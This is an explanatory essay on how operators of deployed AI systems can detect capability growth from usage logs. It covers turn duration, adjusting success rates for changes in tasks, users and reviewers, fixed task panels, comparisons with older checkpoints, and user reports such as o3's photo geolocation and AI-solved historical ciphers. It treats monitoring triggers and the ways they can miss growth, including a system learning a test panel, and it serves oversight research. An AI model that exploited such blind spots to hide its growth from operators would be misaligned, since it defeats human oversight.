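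Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic considers these longest turns the most revealing because they come from the most ambitious uses. An operator who tracked only the average or the median could have missed the change.

Turn duration rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasons that it would have jumped at each launch if more capable models were the only cause. The company suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that improvements to the product helped.

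This reasoning is sensible for a product whose model changes only at a release, although a seven-day average and a gradual switch to the new model would blur any jump. But a deployed system that learned a little every day could produce the same smooth rise, so its operator couldn't use smoothness to rule out growth in the system itself.

After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and if new users seldom start long runs, their arrival would have made long runs a smaller share of all turns. People returning from the holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Anthropic thinks a combination of these and other factors probably caused the decline. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. If that is right, at least one release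 did visibly affect the length of the longest turns.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Some of this increase may come from growing trust, and some from people eventually changing a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

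Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic explains that newcomers check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, so counting every interruption as a failure would make it appear to work worse for them. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, which looks more like a success.

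The agent can also end a turn by asking a question. Claude did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Changing that training would alter turn duration even if Claude's ability to do the work stayed the same, much as Composer's clarifying questions changed its rate of editing.

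### Why better systems can have shorter turns

How long an agent works depends on how much it does and how fast it does it. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that runs the same model but generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Suppose a turn takes 45 minutes, with 30 minutes spent generating text and 15 waiting for tests to run. In fast mode, the text takes 12 minutes and the tests still take 15, so the same work takes 27 minutes. Subagents, which are extra copies of the agent, also shorten turns by working on parts of a task in parallel.

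Skill can shorten turns too. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the model with memory also finished sooner because it spent less effort finding its way around. Learning from past work could therefore shorten turns on familiar tasks while raising the success rate.

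The table shows how the three measures might respond to some simple changes.

| What changes | Turn duration | Human time per task | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator runs the same model faster | Shorter | Same | Same |
| Users hand over longer tasks | Longer | Longer | Same |
| The system learns shortcuts for familiar tasks | Shorter | Same | Little change |
| The system learns to solve harder tasks, but users don't bring any | Same | Same | Longer |

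A trigger based only on turn duration would respond to the second change and miss the fourth. An operator can do better by having a model estimate how long each task would take a person, then tracking the largest tasks the agent completes without help. This removes the effect of speed, but the estimates have their own errors, and the fourth change still can't be detected until someone asks for harder work.

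### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its study that there is a significant deployment overhang, a gap between the autonomy a system could handle and the autonomy users give it. The main evidence is the smooth rise in turn length. If turns lengthen while the model stays the same, the model could presumably have handled the longer turns earlier. Anthropic also points to its own staff, who intervened less over the second half of 2025 while succeeding more often on hard tasks.

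The study also compares the longest turns in Claude Code with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and most of the gap could be because METR's figure measures human time and the other measures agent time. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have included tasks close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do.

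In OpenAI's figures, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At least some of the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do alone may therefore reflect real limits in the agents. But the figures don't show how many of those interventions were necessary, and a researcher may step in just to save time.

There probably is an overhang, with users asking for less than the system can do, since most people take a while to find out what a new tool can do. This can mislead an operator watching for growth in capability. If users gradually give an unchanged system more freedom, its turns get longer and it appears to be growing more capable. Users may also carry on as before when the system does improve, in which case the growth won't appear in the logs.

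### Horizons calculated from real use

Anthropic has tried to estimate a horizon directly from usage. For the January 2026 report by Appel and colleagues, Claude judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it. The conversations were from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers grouped them by type of work task and fitted a straight line to success rate against human time. The usage-based horizon is the human time at which that line reaches 50%.

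Anthropic's summary of the report compares the results with METR's figure for the same model.

| Source of tasks | Time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| METR's fixed tasks | About 2 hours |
| Anthropic's API, mostly business use | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai, mostly consumer use | About 19 hours |

An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anthropic attributes the differences to users breaking complex tasks into smaller steps and correcting Claude as it goes, and to their bringing Claude tasks they expect it to complete.

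A user's corrections alone can greatly increase an agent's chance of finishing a task. If a four-hour task consists of four one-hour steps, and an agent has an 84% chance of success on each, its chance of completing all four alone is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. If a user checks each step and lets the agent retry once after a failure, the chance of getting through each step rises to 97.4%, and the chance of finishing the task rises to 90%. This assumes that the user notices every mistake and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

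The gap between the two Anthropic products fits this explanation. Appel and colleagues classify 52% of Claude.ai conversations as the user learning, refining the work or getting feedback, while most API use is automated. The API involves less human correction, and its figure is closer to METR's. But API tasks are also typically harder, so correction may explain only part of the gap.

The 19-hour figure is also statistically fragile, because when success falls slowly as tasks get longer, small errors in judging success cause large errors in the horizon. If success starts at 70% and falls by one percentage point for each hour of human time, it reaches 50% at 20 hours. If the judge was five points too generous throughout, the correct horizon is 15 hours. If success instead fell by ten points per hour, correcting the same error would only lower the horizon from 2 hours to 1.5.

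### When users choose tasks they expect to work

Selection is harder to see in the logs than correction, because the logs don't include tasks that people decide not to give the system. Suppose four-hour tasks come in two equally common types. The system succeeds on 70% of type A tasks, such as adding a feature to well-organised code, and on 10% of type B tasks, such as tracing an intermittent fault. Its true success rate on four-hour tasks is 40%.

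Users learn from experience that type B rarely works, and type A comes to make up 80% of the four-hour tasks they bring. The logs now show

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

A tester who used an even mix of four-hour tasks would estimate the system's horizon at under four hours, because it fails more than half of them. An operator using the logs would estimate it at over four hours, even though both had measured success correctly.

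Selection can also hide growth. If the system learns to solve 30% of type B tasks, its true average rises by ten points, to 50%, but the logged rate rises by only four, to 62%, because users still bring few type B tasks. Growth is hardest to see in work the system used to fail, where a safety assessor would most want to see it. If users then noticed the improvement and brought more type B tasks, the logged rate could even fall.

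In other settings, usage data gives lower figures than benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most. At the time, the leading models had exceeded 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's older tasks could reliably measure.

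Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Because the extrapolations use a general index of benchmark scores, these ratios may exaggerate the gap between METR's actual measurements and the horizons seen inside the companies. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people assess the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

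Here too, the horizon depends on the success rate required. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes in early September, yet its agents were finishing nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. When success falls this slowly as tasks get longer, lowering the standard from 80% to 50% lengthens the horizon about tenfold.

The low figures may also partly reflect which tasks people choose to delegate. A researcher with many agents loses little by giving one a task it will probably fail, and some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam also discusses. Consumers on Claude.ai seem to have brought tasks they expected to succeed, and their horizon was more than nine times as long as METR's. A usage-based horizon probably depends at least as much on who delegates and what they delegate as on the system doing the work.

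## Separating better systems from changing users and tasks

An ordinary success rate, like a usage-based horizon, averages over whatever work users bring. It can therefore rise because a product attracts easier work, or fall while the system gets better. An operator can't assume, as the second premise does, that a rise reflects the system and not its users.

### How a rate can fall while ability rises

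Suppose that in January 80% of the tasks users bring are easy and 20% are hard. The system succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so the overall rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

By June the system has improved at both, to 92% and 55%, but half of the tasks are now hard:

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 55% = 73.5%

The rate has fallen by 6.5 points, so a trigger that waits for a rise would not fire. To remove the effect of the new tasks, the operator can apply June's success rates to January's mix:

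0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 55% = 84.6%

A standardised success rate is the rate the system would have had if the mix of tasks and users had stayed at a fixed baseline. Demographers adjust for age in the same way when they compare death rates in a town with a young population and a town with an old one.

Moving from 80% to 84.6% changes only the system's ability, which therefore added 4.6 points. Moving from 84.6% to 73.5% changes only the mix, which took away 11.1. In general, let w be the share of tasks in a category and s the success rate there, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later one. Adding up over all the categories,

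change in overall rate = Σ w₀(s₁ − s₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)s₁

The sum on the left is the contribution of ability, and the sum on the right is the contribution of the mix.

The split between ability and task mix depends on which month's mix the operator holds fixed. January's success rates applied to June's mix would give 65%, so on this calculation ability added 8.5 points and the change in mix subtracted 15. Holding January's mix fixed gives a different split that is also correct. The two differ because the system improved most on hard tasks, which make up a larger share of June's mix. An operator should choose in advance which mix to hold fixed, so that it can't later pick the one that gives the smaller rise. It should also look at each category separately, since the 15-point gain on hard tasks is probably more informative than either total.

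### How much the tasks change

Usage can change a lot within a few months. In its March 2026 usage report, Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break, and new sign-ups were bringing in more casual users. Programming was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, which shifted some work from one product's figures to the other's.

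The mix also changes from day to day. In data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Comparing whole weeks easily removes the weekend effect, but an operator needs at least a year of data to measure seasonal effects.

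Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code found a larger change in tasks. Between October and April, debugging fell from 33% to 19% of sessions. Operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Success rates rose over the same months.

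If the more valuable tasks were also harder, the change in mix lowered the success rate, and the true improvement was larger than the raw one. That would fit Appel and colleagues' finding that success falls as tasks get longer. But price is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long, routine report may cost more than a short bug fix that takes insight.

Anthropic has done this kind of decomposition on its own data, though it measured how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than task success. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kind of output, and the rest because they asked for different outputs. Claude Code users also chose the most capable models far more often. Among sessions using Sonnet, a mid-range model, the gap was still 0.26 points. An operator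 that offers several models has to account for which model people use, or it may count a switch to a better model as learning.

### How much the users matter

In the same March report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. During one week in February, the longer-term users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. Part of the gap came from the tasks they chose. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, it was about 3 points, and it was about 4 after also controlling for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

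Practice may explain the gap, but Anthropic also suggests that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got poor results may have left before the study. Whatever the cause, the effect is too small to be mistaken for a large gain in capability. If the share of longer-standing users rose from 40% to 70%, a gap of 4 points would raise the overall success rate by 1.2 points.

When a system keeps a separate memory for each user, its improvement is harder to separate from the user's. Over a year of use, the person gains practice and the system can store notes on that person's work. If the operator attributes the whole difference between new and experienced users to the users' skill, it also excludes growth that comes from the system's memory.

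Users' knowledge of the subject makes more difference than how long they have used the product. In the June study, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate and better users. These figures compare sessions of the same kind and similar value, in the same month. If novices went from 10% to 40% of sessions, and success rates stayed at 15% for novices and 30% for everyone else, the overall verified rate would fall from 28.5% to 24% with no change in the system.

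These figures may overstate the effect of expertise. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the session itself, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user could therefore have looked more expert just because the session went smoothly.

Skilled users can also lower the recorded success rate, because they attempt harder tasks. *A paradox of AI fluency* analysed about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations and found at least one sign of failure in 64% of conversations with the users most practised with AI, compared with 24% for the least practised. The most practised users' tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least practised. The most practised users' failures are also less likely to go unnoticed.

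The same study shows how a single source can distort a trend. More than 4,300 of its conversations used versions of one viral prompt for writing image descriptions, and when the prompt lost popularity, moderately skilled users appeared to decline. Another 1,654 conversations, which seem to have come from someone running an automated agent in a gaming group's chat, produced a sharp rise in the least skilled category in 2025. An operator would want to find clusters like these before interpreting any trend.

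When a better model comes out, some of the gain in task success may come from people learning to use it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this with OpenAI's image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned each of 1,893 people a version of the generator and asked them to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those with the older DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Switching to the better model while keeping the prompts the same produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, which were on average 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 users' prompts.

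This is the same decomposition as in the worked example, with prompts in place of the task mix. The total gain was modest, about 0.19 standard deviations, and describing a picture is very different from directing a coding agent. Still, participants adapted within about 20 minutes, so an operator can't assume user learning is too slow to affect a monthly figure.

### When the reviewers change

The people who score the work can change too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches against a fixed checklist. The average score rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which looks like no improvement.

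But a second reviewer had joined in May and scored about half of every later batch. On the same batches, this reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After adjusting for the difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.102 standard deviations a month. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13. The agent's improvement raised it by 0.48, and the change of reviewers lowered it by 0.34 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

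Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment only because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. If one had replaced the other, lower scores could have meant either a stricter reviewer or a worse agent, with no way to tell which. The first reviewer scored part of every batch, and those scores alone showed a similar trend of 0.124 a month. Subtracting one number for strictness would not have corrected each item on the checklist, because the reviewers' scores differed by 1.40 standard deviations on the agent's delays in responding but only 0.13 on the structure of the conversation.

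Zhang and Esposito point out that a new version of a model judge is in effect a new reviewer. An operator that upgrades its judge can have the old and new versions score the same sessions for a few weeks. This takes little extra work, since it only means grading those sessions twice.

The adjusted trend could still partly reflect a change in the people being interviewed. Software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May, and from June more applicants came through direct, search and paid routes and fewer through referrals. The recordings contained no data on the job or the candidate, so the researchers couldn't adjust for these changes. But the agent improved mainly on the parts of the checklist that engineers had been working on, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Together, these two findings make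 real improvement the more likely explanation.

### Adjusting the logs

An operator can try to isolate the system's contribution in several ways. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Method | What it isolates | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised success rate | Change within each category of task and user | Misses new kinds of task and changes inside a category |
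| Following the same users | Change that new arrivals can't explain | Still includes users' own practice |
| Fixed task panel | Change in the system on known tasks | Tasks become too easy or stop resembling real use |
| Random assignment to an older checkpoint | The effect of updated weights in real use | Some users get a weaker product |
| Runs with memory cleared | The effect of stored notes and skills | Misses changes in the weights |

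Standardisation is the easiest method because it needs only the logs, but it depends on good categories. If the typical "hard" task grows from four hours of human work to eight, the standardised rate may fall even though the system has improved. Narrower categories reduce this problem but leave fewer sessions in each. With 50 sessions in a category and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

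New kinds of task are a worse problem, because a success rate standardised to January's task mix leaves them out. If nobody asked the system to repair a data pipeline in January, that task has a weight of zero, however well the system does it later. An operator looking for new abilities should therefore list new categories separately and record how often the system succeeds at each.

An operator also needs a way to notice when its categories are out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared whole collections of real ChatGPT prompts without first sorting them into categories. Its most sensitive measure gives a score near zero when two collections are very different. The score averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places. The operator could run a similar comparison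 each month and revise its categories when the score drops.

Seegmiller and Preum also found that a change of users can make a trained system look worse. They tuned small models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models tuned on prompts from the test setting. A large general model should be less sensitive to such changes. But an operator that continually trains a system on its customers' requests could see success fall when a different kind of customer arrives, even if the system has lost none of its earlier abilities.

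An operator can avoid part of this problem by tracking only people who were active at both dates. An influx of beginners, such as the one that may have shortened Claude Code's longest turns, then doesn't affect the comparison. But the people tracked have had more practice by the second date, and the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up in between.

Comparing this month's new users with an earlier month's new users removes the effect of practice, but later adopters are different people. In Anthropic's data, the newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. An operator can't fully separate the effects of better systems, practice and changing users from logs alone, because the time since a person signed up always equals today's date minus the sign-up date. Separating them requires an assumption about one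 of the effects, or an experiment.

### Running the same tasks again

A fixed task panel is a set of unchanging tasks that the operator runs repeatedly on the live system. Since neither the tasks nor the users vary, a clear rise in success must come from the system, as long as the scoring stays the same too.

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) tested a marketing assistant 38 times over four weeks without keeping the panel fixed, while the main set of scenarios grew from 59 to 133. Task success showed a statistically significant downward trend, though it never fell below 91.5%. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests, since many of the added scenarios were adversarial or complex. That is plausible, but the same decline would appear if the system had become slightly worse. Scoring the original 59 scenarios separately in every run would distinguish the two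 explanations, and the operator could still add new tests for other purposes.

The median run of Maiorano's tests took about seven minutes, and each extra scenario added about six seconds. At that speed, an operator could test every new version of a system, even one updated as often as Cursor's Composer. With agent tasks that take hours, the operator would have to choose a small sample.

Panels also become less useful over time. A capable system soon solves nearly all the tasks, as METR found with its own suite. A system that learns from use may also learn the panel, so the operator has to test a copy and discard whatever that copy stores. A second, rarely used set of tasks would help the operator tell whether the system had seen the first.

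If each customer has a separate memory store, a general panel could miss most of what the system has learned. Mirtaheri and colleagues' model became much better at working in a particular code repository, and a panel of tasks from other repositories might have shown no gain. The operator could build small panels from the past tasks of a few customers who agree. These would detect learning specific to those customers, but they would cost more to build and represent fewer people.

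### Comparing with an older system

An operator can measure the system's contribution in real use by randomly assigning some work to the current system and some to an older checkpoint at the same time. Seasons, new customers and changes in scoring then affect both groups alike. The results can still differ because of how people respond to each version.

If the operator assigns each user to one version for several weeks, those with the better version may start bringing it harder tasks, and their success rate could end up no higher. If it instead assigns each task to a version after the user has submitted it, the tasks in the two groups will be alike on average. That gives a cleaner estimate of ability but leaves out any change in what people ask for. A user may also get a different version from one task to the next, which could be confusing in a long project.

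The same kind of experiment can measure the effect of memory. GitHub (2026) compared Copilot, its programming assistant, with and without memory among real users. Copilot's agents store facts about a code repository, such as which files have to change together, and use them in later tasks on the same repository. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Feedback on Copilot's code reviews was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without.

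The seven-point difference is good evidence that memory made the agent more useful. But developers may merge a change because it follows the project's conventions, so the difference doesn't show that the agent could solve harder problems. A single comparison also can't show growth over time, so the operator would have to repeat it every month to see whether the difference widens.

Such comparisons get harder once a feature becomes standard. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), individual subscribers now have memory unless they turn it off. Those who turn it off may differ from other users in other ways, perhaps because they work on sensitive code or had bad results with memory, so comparing the two groups would not be a fair test. An operator that wants to keep measuring the effect has to withhold memory from a small random group, and those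 customers get a less useful product.

If the operator can copy a user's files, it can instead repeat a finished task in the background with memory cleared and score both results with automatic tests. No customer gets worse service, but the task costs twice as much to run. The method also works poorly when the user corrected the agent along the way, because those corrections responded to the original agent's mistakes.

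### When harder tasks are a sign of growth

Adjusting for task difficulty can go too far. If users bring harder tasks because the system has improved, the change in tasks is itself a sign of growing capability, and an operator that only adjusts for it may miss that sign.

The image experiment supports this worry. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no detectable benefit over the prompts people had written for the older model. About half the gain came from users writing more detailed prompts, but those prompts helped only because DALL-E 3 could make use of them.

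The adjustment can hide more or less growth, depending on how the operator makes it. For example, if the success curve from the discussion of time horizons has a steepness of 1, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks. If users stick to tasks with that success rate, they move up to one-hour tasks when the horizon doubles to four hours, and the raw success rate stays at 80%. Success on half-hour tasks, however, rises from 80% to 89%. A standardised rate would show this rise, as long as some users still brought half-hour tasks.

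In this example, holding the old task mix fixed reveals growth that the raw success rate doesn't show. This works much less well if the old tasks were already easy. On five-minute tasks, the same doubling of the horizon would raise success only from 96% to 98%.

Adjusting for task difficulty erases measured growth if the operator defines difficulty by how often the current system fails. As the system improves, tasks it used to fail move from "hard" to "easy", and success within each category may hardly change. The operator can avoid this by using a measure that doesn't depend on the system, such as the time a person would need, and by estimating it with the same model and instructions each time.

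Task difficulty is also worth tracking as a separate signal. If success holds steady while tasks get longer, the system may well have improved. But an advertising campaign aimed at engineers, or growing confidence among existing users, could produce the same pattern. To find the cause, the operator could keep a random group of users on an older checkpoint for several weeks and compare the tasks the two groups bring. The update probably caused the change if tasks get harder only for users on the new version, but something else is responsible if they get harder at the same rate in both groups.

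### People who won't work without AI

Experiments also have a selection problem, and it gets worse as systems improve. METR (2026) encountered it while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. In METR's first study, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI. A second study, begun in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't choose tasks to suit the condition. But they could still leave tasks out of the study.

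Between 30% and 50% of the developers in METR's study said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks contributed to the problem. Some participants often failed to finish tasks for which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.

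The developers who returned from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most, but it calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

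METR expects this selection to become stronger as AI improves. An example with invented numbers shows how that could reverse a trend. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 60% on another 40, for an average saving of 30%. If developers withhold 30 of the 40 tasks with the larger saving, the study finds an average saving of 17%. AI then improves and saves 80% on those 40 tasks, which raises the true average to 38%. But developers now withhold all 40, so the study finds a saving of 10%.

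An operator is in a better position than METR because its users have less to lose. For some tasks they would get an older version of the system instead of working by hand, and the operator can assign the version after they submit the task. But users who notice that the service is uneven may take their hardest work to a competitor, and they have more reason to leave if the system has improved a lot since the older version.

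A newer checkpoint would make the difference less noticeable, but each comparison would cover only a little growth. The operator could compare each month's version with the one before and add up the results, though the errors would also accumulate. If each monthly estimate has an independent margin of error of two points, the yearly total has a margin of about seven.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which might persuade more people to comply. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect. A third option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks. An operator can do the equivalent by running a fixed task panel, without asking any user to accept a weaker system.

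## User reports of unexpected abilities

A fixed task panel can only reveal growth at tasks the operator thought to include. Users try many other things, and sometimes they find that a system can do something nobody expected. Their reports can identify a new ability that does not show up in an average. Suppose 500 of a million sessions a month involve a task the system always fails, and it then learns to succeed at 80% of them. The overall success rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points, far too little to notice, but the operator could learn what to test from a single surprised user's message.

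### What determines the number of reports

An operator hears about a new ability only if someone gives the system a task that would show it (exposure), the system succeeds (ability), the user recognises that this is new (noticing), and the user tells the operator (willingness to report). Roughly,

reports = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share reported

The table uses invented numbers.

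| What changes | Attempts | Success rate | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2 |
| The system succeeds twice as often | 20,000 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 4 |
| A news story describes the ability | 20,000 | 5% | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| The story also attracts more attempts | 200,000 | 5% | 50% | 10% | 500 |

Doubling the system's ability adds two reports, while the news story adds 48 with no change in the system. Readers of the story know what to look for and know that others will be interested. If they try it themselves, exposure also rises.

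Launching a new model has a similar effect, because people experiment with what they know is new. A deployed system that keeps learning can improve without any announcement, so its users have less reason to explore, and a new ability could go unreported for longer.

### Locating photos with o3

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could crop, rotate and zoom in on a user's images while reasoning about them, and search the web for what they found. That same week The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, reported on the models' skill at geolocation, which means working out where a photo was taken. Users gave the models photos of menus, self-portraits and landscapes, and the models often identified the right place.

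OpenAI had tested an earlier model's ability to work out where a photo was taken. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the model's safety tests, warned that geolocation could reveal the whereabouts of people who wanted to keep them private. It reported that the model usually couldn't identify a location more precisely than the city. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reported tests of whether the models would identify people in photos, but no geolocation test. The launch announcement, *Thinking with images* (2025), included no geolocation benchmark either. OpenAI had known about the risk for 19 months, but published no new measurement when it gave its models tools that were likely to make them better at geolocation.

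It is less clear how much the system had changed. According to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, earlier models could also locate photos, but the new ones examined them in more detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes two public benchmarks. Google's Gemini beat o3 on one, and OpenAI's older o1 came first on the other, with GPT-4o not far behind. But Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan calling the step from o1 to o3 a "major capability jump". Probably the models had improved somewhat, but users had mostly discovered an ability that already existed. The ability was also easier to notice in o3, which sometimes guessed a photo's location without being asked.

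The reports gave a poor idea of how well o3 could locate photos. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander followed up a claim by the journalist Kelsey Piper that o3 had identified the exact beach in a photo. He gave o3 five pictures with the hidden location data removed. The model correctly placed some rocks near a village in Nepal, but it put a patch of Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. One of the blog's readers tried ten photos. The model got within about three kilometres on four and missed three by more than 3,000 kilometres. It did best at tourist sites.

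Piper had also written a very long prompt that she said improved the results significantly, so her skill accounted for part of the performance that impressed people. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had to turn off ChatGPT's memory features because the model would otherwise use earlier conversations as clues. An operator checking such a report should therefore repeat the task with memory cleared, to find out whether the system has a general skill or is relying on stored information about where the user lives.

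An ability that users report can also get worse in a later version. The investigative group Bellingcat has repeatedly tested how well models can work out where a photo was taken. The journalism network GIJN reports that on one of these tests two GPT-5 models did worse than their predecessors, placing a beach in the wrong country. Most people still don't know that widely available AI tools can tell where their photos were taken, according to Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*.

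### Solving historical ciphers

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. On 11 February 2026, he wrote on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), that AI had failed at a simple puzzle from a television series, in which the solver factorises a large number and turns the exponents into letters. Eight months later, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported him as saying that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

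The list works a little like a fixed task panel. The messages never change, and a correct solution is usually easy to recognise because it produces sensible text. But nobody recorded how many people had tried each cipher or which models they had used.

*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes an early success at the end of August. Jaff asked Anthropic's model to find and solve an unsolved cipher. It chose a puzzle of 64 numbers that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart published in a book in 1653, and solved it in 44 minutes. Each number pointed to a word in one of 32 short sections of the book, and the first letters of those words spelled a rhyming prayer for Charles II. The model then adapted the idea to a longer cipher by Urquhart and recovered all but nine letters. It also updated its saved notes, which might help it with the same user's next cipher.

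Jaff had tried other leading models for months without getting a verified solution, which suggests the system had changed. But Jaff thinks other models might have solved this cipher too, because the clue was simple once someone noticed it, and credits Fable mainly with picking a promising problem. Jaff had also encouraged Fable by pointing to its successes in mathematics. A fair comparison would require giving the older models the same cipher and encouragement.

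By 9 September, readers were discussing the result under a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026). On 17 September the blogger prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, published GPT-6 Astra's solution to a message from November 1918. The model had used a key that historians already knew, but which the Germans supposedly adopted only in December. It then checked the decoded text against a British cruiser's log. In *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Schneier quotes an account of a user who asked the model to try the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine. GPT-6 Astra picked one, wrote its own Enigma simulator and found the key. According to a comment signed by Frode Weierud, who works on these messages, this inspired an attack on another of them, which succeeded on 20 September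 with Claude Opus 5.

The reports probably reflect both better models and more people trying. A study published in June by Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, most of which used simple substitution ciphers. Breaking an Enigma message almost unaided is much harder, so the newer models were very likely better. But many old ciphers had also received little attention, and more people tried them once word spread. Carter Church, an engineer who used GPT-6 Astra to decode a Napoleonic letter in six hours, told AFP that historians have more important problems and that AI mostly brings persistence.

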